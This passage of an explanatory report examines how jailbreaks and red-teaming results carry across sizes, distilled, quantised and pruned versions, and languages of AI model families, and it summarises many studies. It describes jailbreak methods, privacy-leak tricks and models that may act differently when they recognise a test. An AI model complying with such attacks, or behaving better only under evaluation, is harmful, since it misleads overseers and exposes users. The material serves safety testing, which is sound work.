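Phi's advantage is less certain. Pal's correction for unclear replies lowers Phi's rate from 25.4% to 16.2%, about the same as the large Llama model's. The correction also lowers the small Llama model's rate, to 36.4%, but Phi still does better than that model, which is similar in size.

Pal also looked for an explanation inside Phi and the smallest Qwen model. He recorded each model's internal activity on 120 pairs of examples, one in which it refused and one in which it complied. On plain requests, the average patterns for refusing and complying were 6.78 standard deviations apart in Phi and 1.58 in Qwen. With templates, the distance fell to 3.97 in Phi and 0.36 in Qwen, so the two patterns looked almost the same in Qwen. This fits the idea that safety training gave Phi a firmer distinction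 between refusing and complying. But Phi is more than seven times larger than that Qwen model, so the difference could also come from size.

This is fairly encouraging for developers, because a small model doesn't have to be easy to break and more safety training may help. However, two models in the same family may still differ in how easily they break after similar training, and their developer has to attack both to find out.

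### Failures that need no jailbreak

Whether smaller models are easier to break also depends on which failure the tester is looking for. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) shows this with Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The study also tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five other families. The requests were ordinary sentences in six languages, with no jailbreaks.

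In the privacy tests, the model played an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or tax office. Its instructions contained three invented personal records and told it to give each user only their own data. The user then tried to get someone else's data, sometimes by asking for it directly and sometimes by giving a wrong value, such as a false social security number, and asking the model to correct it.

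In another test, on copyright, the user pasted in a news article, story or piece of software with its author's name and asked the model to help remove the credit or republish the work as the user's own. The table also includes a test in which models had to describe a historical Swiss programme that took about 600 children of the Yenish minority from their families, and one in which they had to say who was to blame in a situation where nobody could know.

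| Failure | Apertus, 8 billion | Apertus, 70 billion | The larger model in the other five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a record when asked directly | 26% | 4% | Better in four, equal in one |
| Disclosing a record while correcting a wrong value | 96% | 95% | Better in all five |
| Removing authorship | 54% | 70% | Worse in all five |
| Failing to describe the forced removals | 75% | 22% | Better in all five |
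| Blaming a person from a stereotyped group | 28% | 12% | Worse in three, better in two |

The larger Apertus looked much safer than the smaller one when asked for a record directly, but there was almost no difference between them when they were asked to correct a mistake. Across both versions, in 90% of the replies to correction requests that leaked a record, Apertus pointed out that the value was wrong and supplied the right one. It apparently treated the request as a check on an entry rather than a disclosure. A stricter rule that specifically forbade such corrections reduced the leak rate only to 93% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger one.

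The larger model removed authorship more often in all six families. If size made no difference and the families were independent, all six would differ in the same direction only about 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence that size matters, since Otroshi Shahreza tested several kinds of failure and one of them might show such a pattern by chance.

A plausible explanation is that removing a credit without damaging the text is a simple editing task, and a model may not treat the request as dangerous. A more capable model that follows instructions closely will do the task better. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly warned that the larger Phi-3 models may be easier to manipulate because they follow instructions well. Greater knowledge has the opposite effect on the history question, because the larger models were more likely to have learned what had happened.

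These results avoid some of the problems in the jailbreak studies. Otroshi Shahreza mainly used fixed checks, such as whether a protected number appeared in the reply, and two language models agreed with the checks on leaks and authorship in at least 94% of cases. He also ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. But the figures for direct requests come from only 90 scenarios per model, and the smaller Apertus model leaked mostly when its instructions were in Italian. The difference between 26% and 4% might therefore be smaller in another set of languages.

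The smaller Apertus model also had a final training stage that the larger one lacked, meant to align it with its developers' written principles. This probably doesn't explain the results, because comparison with published versions from earlier stages shows that the extra stage changed the tested failures very little. Before that stage, the smaller model removed authorship 56% of the time, still well below the larger model's 70%.

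The earlier versions show that even the clearest difference between the two sizes depends partly on training. The 70-billion-parameter model disclosed records in reply to 32% of direct requests until a late training stage, which taught it to prefer some answers over others, reduced this to 4%. The same kind of training barely changed the smaller model's rate for direct requests, but it raised the rate at which that model disclosed records while correcting a wrong value, from 82% to 97%. Applying the same training to a whole family can therefore improve one model and make another worse.

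### Commercial siblings

Most of these experiments used open models, some more than a hundred times larger than the smallest in their family. Results differ much less between commercial models, though developers don't publish the sizes of most of them. In Pal's test, templates succeeded 13.4% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.4% of the time against the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

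Wu and colleagues developed attacks on a Qwen model and tried them unchanged on three Claude models. On average, the attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 20.8% against Sonnet 4.5 and 17.5% against Opus 4.5, so the smallest model was the most vulnerable to them. These averages don't show whether the same individual attacks worked on all three.

Harmful requests written as poems produced the opposite result. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano, both small models, refused these requests more consistently than larger models in their families. Small models may be worse at understanding metaphor and so miss the request hidden in the poem, or they may refuse more readily when a request seems strange. The study didn't test either explanation. The first would match Microsoft's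 experience with encoded text, which small models often can't read.

If the small model is safe only because it doesn't understand the attack, that protection may disappear as small models improve. The developer would then need to repeat the test even if it hadn't changed the model's safety training.

### Is the small model's answer as harmful?

A higher success rate doesn't always mean more harm, because a small model's answer may be wrong or incomplete. None of these studies measured how much an attacker could have achieved with the answers. In Pal's results, templates succeeded 5.6 times as often against the smallest Qwen model as against the largest. An attacker who makes one attempt on each is therefore more likely to get usable help from the large model only if its harmful answers are more than 5.6 times as likely to be usable. This threshold falls to about 3.5 after Pal's correction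 for unclear replies.

For a difficult task, such as finding a new flaw in well-defended software, the difference in quality could easily be greater than that. A model with half a billion parameters may give no useful help even if it doesn't refuse. This supports the usual decision to put the most specialist effort into the flagship when testing for severe dangers. The argument is weaker when the sibling is a model such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI also rates High, because Luna's answers could be useful to an attacker even if Sol's would be better.

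Other harms require very little ability from the model. In the privacy tests, it only had to copy a number from its instructions, and a hospital patient whose diagnosis leaks is harmed equally whether the assistant has 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. For failures like these, the attack success rate is a much better guide to the risk, so an organisation that plans to use the cheaper model should test that model directly.

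## Do findings on one model carry over to the others?

A jailbreak that works on one model in a family will often work on another, so it is worth trying on all of them. A test that finds no problems in one model is a much less reliable guide to the others, even when their training is nearly identical.

When an attack works on one model, a tester can replay the prompt on a sibling in seconds. A clean result is harder to carry over, because it covers many attacks, including ones nobody tried. If 300 independent attempts on a flagship all fail, that kind of attack probably succeeds on the flagship less than 1% of the time. But this sets no limit on the success rate for a sibling, because some attacks may work only on the sibling, and tests on the flagship can't reveal them.

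### Attackers who try the whole family

Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, studied an attacker who tries the same harmful request on several models and needs only one of them to answer. In one experiment, they attacked two sizes of LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, using an automated method that made a separate adversarial image for each request and each model. The attack succeeded on 16.7% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter model, 34.3% against the 7-billion-parameter one, and 38.9% against at least one of the two.

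Those three figures are enough to work out how far the failures overlap. The table gives the result per 1,000 requests.

| | 7-billion model failed | 7-billion model held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion model failed | 121 | 46 | 167 |
| 13-billion model held | 222 | 611 | 833 |

Of the requests that broke the larger model, 72% also broke the smaller one. But the smaller model failed on 27% of the requests that the larger one withstood. If a tester picked ten of those requests at random, there would be about a 95% chance that the smaller model failed on at least one. A clean result on the smaller model was better evidence about the larger one, which failed on only 7% of the requests that the smaller one withstood. Testing the weaker model first therefore helps, but a developer can't tell which model is weaker from size alone.

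The attacker made a new image for each model, so these figures show which requests both models were vulnerable to, not whether the same image would have worked on both.

Attacking both models raised the success rate by only 4.6 percentage points over attacking the weaker one alone. The gain was larger in a group of four LLaVA models, where the success rate rose from 75.2% against the weakest to 87.6% against any of them. That group mixed three versions of LLaVA and different underlying language models, so the models were probably less alike than most siblings. Across four text models from different families, the success rate of another automated attack rose from 46.2% to 75.0%. An attacker who tries several close siblings may therefore gain little over attacking only the weakest.

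### Training the same model twice

Chang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how far jailbreaks carry over, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They wanted to know whether training the same model twice would produce the same weaknesses. For each of 25 mixes of training text, they took three models with a billion parameters that differed only in the pretraining seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting values and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models.

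Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean both models were weak on the same prompts.

The table also shows how often a prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten did the same to the other. The last column shows how often an attack template that beat a second template by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model did worse than the second on the other model.

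| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreak carries over | Template's lead reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the change in models' weaknesses comes from the new pretraining run, and using different data adds little. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs of models when only the order of the safety training changed, but in 27% when the pretraining run changed. Repeating a run with its original seed didn't reproduce exactly the same weaknesses (the correlation was 0.844), apparently because tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic build up during training.

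Failures still carried over quite well on average. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another from the same recipe but a different run. The prompts broke the second model only about 7% less often. The correlations are high partly because all the models refuse the plainest requests and give way to the strongest templates. When the researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request, the gap between models that shared a run and models that didn't grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A tester can therefore expect a strong template to stay fairly strong on another model, but can't predict which harmful requests it will unlock there.

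The pretraining run also affected how often a model broke. A model's average rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two models in a family could come from chance in training rather than from their sizes.

These results suggest that developers should search for jailbreaks separately in sibling models from different pretraining runs, even if the siblings share the same data and safety training. An update that keeps the pretrained network and changes only the later training is more likely to keep the previous version's weaknesses. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the safety examples, and a real update usually changes much more.

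The study compared only models of equal size, so it doesn't show how much a difference in size within a family would add. Its largest models had only a billion parameters, because the compute needed to repeat pretraining soon becomes very large. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor. They did find the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with a second set of safety data.

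Their automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 0.528, and an audit lowered that to 0.278. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers themselves, models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more than models that didn't, so the judge's errors don't seem to explain the main result.

Outsiders often don't know how a developer made its smaller models, but the pattern of failures might help them find out. In this study, 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time. Nobody has shown that this works between models of different sizes or after very different safety training.

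### Similar models share more weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak will carry over to another model. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and had each model answer each of the 10,329 prompts ten times. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it was to the attacker. They defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of the ten scores, and counted the jailbreak as successful on another model if the best of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

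They measured the similarity of two models on harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they recorded the model's internal activity about four-fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity. This gives a set of neighbouring pairs for each model. If G₁ and G₂ are the two sets, then

similarity = (pairs in both G₁ and G₂) ÷ (pairs in either G₁ or G₂).

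Two models score highly if they treat the same prompts as similar, even if their networks differ in size. A developer can therefore compare a flagship with a sibling without sending harmful requests to either.

The stronger a jailbreak was on one model, the more likely it was to work on another, and its strength was a more accurate predictor when the two models were similar. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones, so low similarity does not justify skipping testing the same jailbreak on the other model. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

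This is useful for deciding which attacks to replay first, but it doesn't mean that a clean result on one model will hold for another. Angell and colleagues measured how well the prompts' strength on one model predicted their ranking by success on another. A sibling model could have the same ranking and still fail on twice as many prompts. They also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the main result doesn't show whether attacks transfer better from large models to small ones or the reverse.

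To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, researchers trained three student models, each to imitate a teacher model from another family, using 52,000 harmless instructions. They added refusals written by the student so that it wouldn't lose its ability to refuse. In the clearest case, a Qwen model's similarity to its Gemma teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42. For all three students, jailbreaks that worked on the student worked better on the teacher after this training, although the training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

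Distillation between models in the same family had almost no effect on their similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that these models are already about as similar as distillation can make them, because developers often distilled the smaller model from a larger one or trained both on the same data. If so, testers should expect many jailbreaks to carry over within a family. This fits Chang and colleagues' results, in which even models trained on different data shared many weak points.

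### Distillation and fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A model distilled from a larger one may share its teacher's weaknesses and also have new ones. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small models that already refused harmful requests and used only harmless instructions to train each one to imitate a larger model from the same maker. They did this once with plain text and once in chat format, which adds special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. They also fine-tuned the small models on the same instructions without a teacher.

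The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, the shared set of harmful requests. The researchers tested every model in chat format.

| Small model | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned only, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

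Training in chat format made all three models less safe, although none of the training examples was harmful. Only Llama became much less safe with distillation from a teacher than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety as much as distillation did. The same was true of Gemma on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, where the success rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with distillation and to 53.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

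Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Their evidence is mixed, because Gemma's large increase on SORRY-Bench appeared only when both teacher and student used chat format. The rate was 18.3% when only the student used chat format and 16.9% when only the teacher did.

These student models had already been trained to refuse, so the experiment best represents a company that further trains a finished small model. A developer that distils a model first and trains it to refuse afterwards may get different results. In both cases, a refusal test run before the last round of training is out of date.

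A teacher model's resistance to jailbreaks does not always carry over to its students, even when the distillation is meant to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes using OpenAI's o1-mini as a teacher. Jailbreaks had succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the students became less safe than they were before distillation. The researchers think distillation may have magnified the teacher's small flaws or caused the students to lose some of their earlier safety training.

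Filtering the training data may not prevent this either. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on 2025 experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. Testers who find an unwanted tendency in a flagship should therefore look for it in every model distilled from that flagship, even if the training examples look harmless.

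### Quantised copies need their own test

Quantisation changes a model far less than distillation does, and refusals often survive it, but the effect on refusals depends on the model and the exact rounding method.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The worst cases came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common ways of storing weights in 4 bits.

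The same quantisation method affected models in the same family very differently. Refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but by 23 and 21 points in the 3-billion version. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also cites evidence that the safety of smaller models varies more from one quantisation method to another. So a developer that checks a quantised flagship can't assume that the same process is safe for the rest of the family.

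Some quantised copies refuse more than the original. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% after a different 4-bit conversion. The quantised copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A Qwen model of similar size changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the quantised Qwen continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

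Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Random changes to the weights moved the results up or down, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the actual rounding error reversed the effect, and scaling the error scaled the effect roughly in proportion. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding. This may be why published studies disagree, and it means that knowing a copy is 4-bit isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

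Kadadekar and Kaya do agree about one popular format, Q4_K_M. It changed refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points in all six of Kadadekar's models and had no clear effect on the two Kaya tried. But even this format isn't automatically safe, because Kadadekar rejected one of the six copies after further safety checks.

Individual jailbreaks can start or stop working on a copy of a model even when the overall rate stays the same. Kaya's 8-bit copies were almost identical to the originals, and their overall rates hardly changed, but the judge's verdict changed on between 3% and 10% of prompts. A tester who replays one old jailbreak on a copy and gets a refusal has therefore learned very little. Kaya recommends running the same large set of prompts on the original and the copy, with an 8-bit copy as a control.

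The kind of failure can also differ between models. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, reduced the precision of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 4 bits and found that it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%. Its ability to follow clear instructions barely changed. Compliance with other harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with 300 requests, that increase could be due to chance. In the 1.7-billion version, compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense, which a judge may have mistaken for compliance.

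Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for an attack that would work only on the quantised copy of the 4-billion-parameter model. On requests they hadn't used in the search, the attack lowered harmful compliance in the original from 35.9% to 32.6% and raised it in the quantised copy from 44.1% to 46.2%. The effect is small, but a tester who tried this attack only on the original would have concluded that it made the model safer.

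### Pruning can go either way

Pruning is riskier if refusals depend on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes evidence that removing a few neurons can badly weaken a model's safety training. A developer that prunes whatever contributes least to general performance could remove some of these neurons without noticing.

Pruning methods can protect the parts of a model involved in refusing. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports tests of one such method on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 30% of the network pruned. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with a standard method that used the same amount of computing.

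Pruning can make a model safer. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), researchers removed half of a Llama 2 model's weights with a method designed to strengthen refusals. The pruned model resisted 91.6% of harmful requests, slightly more than the original did with an added safety instruction. The same method helped another model, Vicuna, much less, and it still resisted only 6.3%.

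None of these experiments closely matches Ministral 3, whose developers trained each model on a very large amount of text after pruning it. That training could restore lost refusals or change them again, so only testing the finished model can show what it refuses.

### Small models as cheap test beds

If failures carry over, a tester can look for attacks on a small model and try only the best ones on the expensive flagship. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes an attack that first learns which jailbreak methods work best and then uses them. Against the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time when it had learned on that same model, 87% when it had learned on the 12-billion version, and about 82% when it had learned on the 4-billion version. A tester could therefore have done most of the exploring on the small model.

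This can be true even though Chang and colleagues found that the best template usually changes between pretraining runs. If several templates are almost equally strong, the best one can change while the previous best still works well, and a tester doesn't need the very best.

The approach also works from large models to small ones. Attack methods chosen on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded 83% to 91% of the time against five smaller models, four of them from Google's Gemma family. A developer that has already searched its flagship model thoroughly can reuse the results on the rest of the family with little extra effort.

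A small model is a poor substitute for the flagship when an attack depends on an ability the small model lacks, such as reading encoded text. A search on the small model would discard encoded attacks that might work on the flagship. Small models are useful for finding attacks, but the flagship still needs its own search when a search on a small model finds nothing.

### Replaying old jailbreaks on new models

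AI developers use old jailbreaks as regression tests, replaying them on new models to check that faults they once fixed haven't returned. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that Astra resisted them. It also ran new automated red-teaming with its latest attackers and found Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no success rates for the replayed attacks.

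Replaying old attacks on a new model is worthwhile because they often still work. In Chang and colleagues' study, 61% of the prompts that reliably broke one model also reliably broke another from a new pretraining run. If a developer replayed 50 such prompts on a new model and none worked, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer could conclude that its new training or safeguards had stopped those attacks.

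Passing a regression test is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks. The prompts are in the test because they broke an earlier model, so they may miss the new model's weaknesses. The developer may also have trained the new model on those prompts. To check for this effect, the developer can keep some old jailbreaks out of training and compare the results. If the model resists the jailbreaks it was trained on much better than the ones held out, it has learned to recognise particular attacks and may still be open to variations on them.

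Testers can reuse the same library of attacks across a family. A jailbreak that outside experts found on Sol would take seconds to try on Terra and Luna, and one that a user found on Luna could be tried on Sol. Testers should try each attack many times, since one that works one time in twenty will usually fail on the first replay. They should also run the attacks on the finished products, since Luna has fewer filters than Sol.

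### Do larger models notice tests more often?

A clean result is also less convincing if the model recognised the test and behaved better as a result. In Apollo Research's tests, Sol's outputs sometimes mentioned that it might be being tested. If flagships notice tests more often than other models in the family do, their results may overstate their safety the most, even though they are tested most thoroughly.

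*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability to recognize tests rises predictably with size. The study covered 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Phi-3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, possibly due to test questions in the training data.

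A later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), included Qwen and didn't find the same trend. It examined 11 models from three families, using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity to tell whether it is processing a test. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal didn't rise steadily with size and was sometimes weaker in larger models. Two checks found no sign that memorised test questions explained the result. Gemma 2 didn't follow the earlier trend either, so leaving out Qwen wouldn't have removed the discrepancy.

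The signal was also strongest in different layers, the later ones in small models and the earlier ones in large models, so a detector tuned on a small model could miss it in the flagship.

An internal signal doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during tests. The 2026 study found that the signal and the model's behaviour often didn't match, and that the relationship varied by family. There isn't yet good reason to assume that a flagship's clean results are more or less inflated than a sibling's. A developer can check by giving each model the same harmful requests twice, once in an obvious test and once in a setting that looks like ordinary use, and comparing how often it refuses in each.

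## Which languages are tested, and on which models?

Developers and researchers do most of their red-teaming in English, as Otroshi Shahreza notes, citing a 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues. Developers who bring in speakers of other languages may give them only one model to attack. Within a family, a small model's answers in less common languages are therefore the most likely to go untested. Two families of open models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and the Swiss Apertus 1.5, show how differently developers handle this.

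### Phi-3.5: four languages on one model

Microsoft released the first Phi-3 models in April 2024, with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Its red team tested them only in English, because Microsoft hadn't trained them on curated data in other languages. In August it added the multilingual models Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-MoE, a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how fluent speakers red-teamed the MoE model by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The testers translated the same harmful requests, on subjects such as violence, sexual content and hate speech, into each language. They also added well-known jailbreaks to requests the model usually refused, and tried role-playing over several turns, sometimes in settings specific to one culture.

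The model behaved much the same in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and withstood the common jailbreaks, but role-playing got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. It also often refused in English when the tester had written in another language. The team did not extensively test languages with less training text, and warned that safety training in English might not work as well in them.

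Haider and colleagues describe no such manual test of Phi-3.5-mini, but Microsoft ran automated benchmarks on both models. The table shows how often each model refused malicious prompts (higher is better) and how often it continued harmful content in simulated conversations (lower is better).

| Language | Refused, mini | Refused, MoE | Continued harm, mini | Continued harm, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
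| Chinese | 69.1% | 65.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| French | 87.4% | 86.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| German | 88.1% | 88.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 60.0% | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 87.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The two models refused almost equally often in German, but in Japanese, mini refused 11 percentage points less often than the other model. The refusal test had about 2,800 prompts per language, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer that compared the models only in German would have missed it.

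A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harm, because a model can answer a malicious prompt harmlessly. The MoE model refused far fewer prompts in Chinese than in Spanish, yet it continued harmful content at about the same low rate in both, and the human testers found little difference between them. To know whether mini's missing refusals in Japanese matter, someone has to read the answers it gave instead.

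Microsoft published no Dutch results for Phi-3.5-mini, because Dutch was in the manual test but not in the reported benchmarks. The role-playing attack would have been the most useful to repeat on mini, because it was the one that worked on the larger model. Mini is also small enough to run on a phone, where Microsoft can't monitor conversations.

### Apertus 1.5: five languages on both models

The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus took a broader approach for version 1.5, released in October 2026. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that the team tests every release candidate by hand, and that a bad enough result can stop a release. The testers used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The team chose Serbian because it is a low-resource language, uses a different alphabet (Cyrillic) and has many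 speakers in Switzerland.

For the most serious misuse, such as weapons and child sexual abuse, testers also examined versions of the models with the refusals removed, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. With the ordinary versions, the testers posed as users with an innocent interest and tried to get harmful help over several conversations. The team also gave outside evaluators early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking skills, the government's Spiez Laboratory tested knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk.

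The models refused fewer requests about weapons in Serbian than in other languages. In those other languages, they consistently warned users about harmful health advice and almost always rejected a false claim that a real person had been sued, but they did neither reliably in Serbian.

The team released the models anyway. This seems reasonable for weapons, because even the versions without refusals gave no recipe complete enough to follow at home, so a missed refusal reveals little. For health advice, the team's reason was that Apertus still did better than other common open models. That is less convincing, because other models doing worse doesn't make bad advice without a warning any safer for a Serbian speaker.

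Xu and colleagues give one set of findings for both sizes, so readers can't tell whether the 8-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion one or both failed in Serbian. An automated translation test suggests that the smaller model has a particular problem with the language. Its score for translating English into Cyrillic Serbian fell from 54.9 in version 1.0 to 8.2 in version 1.5. If the model has trouble writing Serbian at all, that may explain some of its safety failures.

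It would also make Serbian a poor stand-in for other low-resource languages. The team didn't include Swiss German or Romansh in its hand tests, although both are in the training data. In Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the same model's translation score rose from 51.4 to 62.2 between the two versions. The model could therefore be safer in Romansh than in Serbian, or it could have faults in Romansh that a test in Serbian wouldn't reveal.

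Some refusals may carry over from larger languages to smaller ones. The team found that when the 8-billion-parameter model translates a low-resource language, it relies partly on its internal representation of a related, better-resourced one. It might use Italian in this way for Romansh, and German for Swiss German. But the study examined translation, and nobody has shown that refusals carry over in the same way.

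The team found bilingual people to rate translations into Sursilvan and two Swiss German dialects, so a shortage of speakers can't fully explain why these languages were left out. It also tested version 1.0 on a knowledge benchmark with questions about Switzerland in five languages, including Romansh (*Apertus*, 2025). But 13 of the 15 safety and alignment benchmarks listed for version 1.5 cover only one language, while one of the knowledge tests covers 45. Otroshi Shahreza has since tested both model sizes with requests in Swiss German and Romansh, though no native speaker checked the wording.

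Experience with version 1.0 shows why hand-testing in several languages is worthwhile. Most user complaints were that the model's text broke down in long conversations, especially when the user switched language. The benchmarks hadn't measured this, so the team added an automated check for repetitive text. When the team tested version 1.5 by hand, it found that the model claimed in some languages to come from another company.

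### Why developers leave languages out

Cost is the most obvious reason, since each added language requires fluent speakers and another set of tests for every model. Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE by hand because it had few earlier multilingual exercises to learn from. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues argue in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) that people would need too much time and money to hold adversarial conversations with every model in every language it supports.

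Automated judges don't fully solve this problem. Microsoft asked its models to rate the toxicity of about 1,000 prompts in each of seven languages, and compared their ratings with people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 0.16 and 0.21, so a developer that used its cheapest model to grade answers in these languages would get very unreliable results. The larger Phi-3.5-MoE did better in all seven languages, scoring between 0.25 and 0.38, but not well enough to replace a person.

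Many harms are also local, so a list of prompts that works well in one country can miss the scams, slurs and rumours that matter most in another. For its tests on sexual abuse, the Apertus team used cases from Swiss Supreme Court decisions, and for disinformation it asked about disputed territories. These questions need testers who know the law or the politics behind them. The team says it tested non-violent crime only minimally, because people will use the model in many countries with different laws.

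### Using machine translation instead

A developer without fluent testers can translate its English attacks. Singhania and colleagues, who work at Amazon, automated whole conversations in this way. To test a model in Hindi, for example, their system works as follows:

1. People write some opening messages in English, and a language model uses them as examples to write many more.
2. A translation service puts an opening message into Hindi, and the system sends it to the model under test.
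3. The service translates the model's reply into English.
4. Another language model reads the conversation in English and writes the attacker's next message.
5. The system translates that message into Hindi and sends it, and the cycle continues until the model has given five replies.
6. A judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the English version and decides whether any reply was unsafe.

The attacks covered six models and seven languages. On average, they succeeded in 41% of conversations in English, 45% in Spanish, 48% in French, 53% in German, 59% in Arabic, 66% in Hindi and 71% in Japanese.

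The gap between languages grew as the conversations went on. Among the four larger models, the attack success rate in English rose from 21% after one message to 36% after five, while in Japanese it rose from 34% to 62%. Success rates in English, Spanish, French and German were similar after one message, but by the fifth, attacks in German succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than in English. A translated benchmark with one message per test would have missed most of that difference.

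To check whether machine translation had weakened the attacks, the researchers used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues paired with human translations. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, human and machine translations worked about equally well as opening messages. In Bengali, the human translations worked better, but by less than 5 percentage points. This is encouraging for fairly common languages, but the comparison covered only the first message of each conversation.

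Machine translation is probably much worse for the languages with the fewest testers. The Amazon service covers 75 languages, while the Apertus models trained on more than 1,000. When bilingual raters scored translations by four models for the Apertus team, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 got 0 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan. No model scored above 35 for translating English into either Swiss German dialect. An attack may fail only because the translation garbled it.

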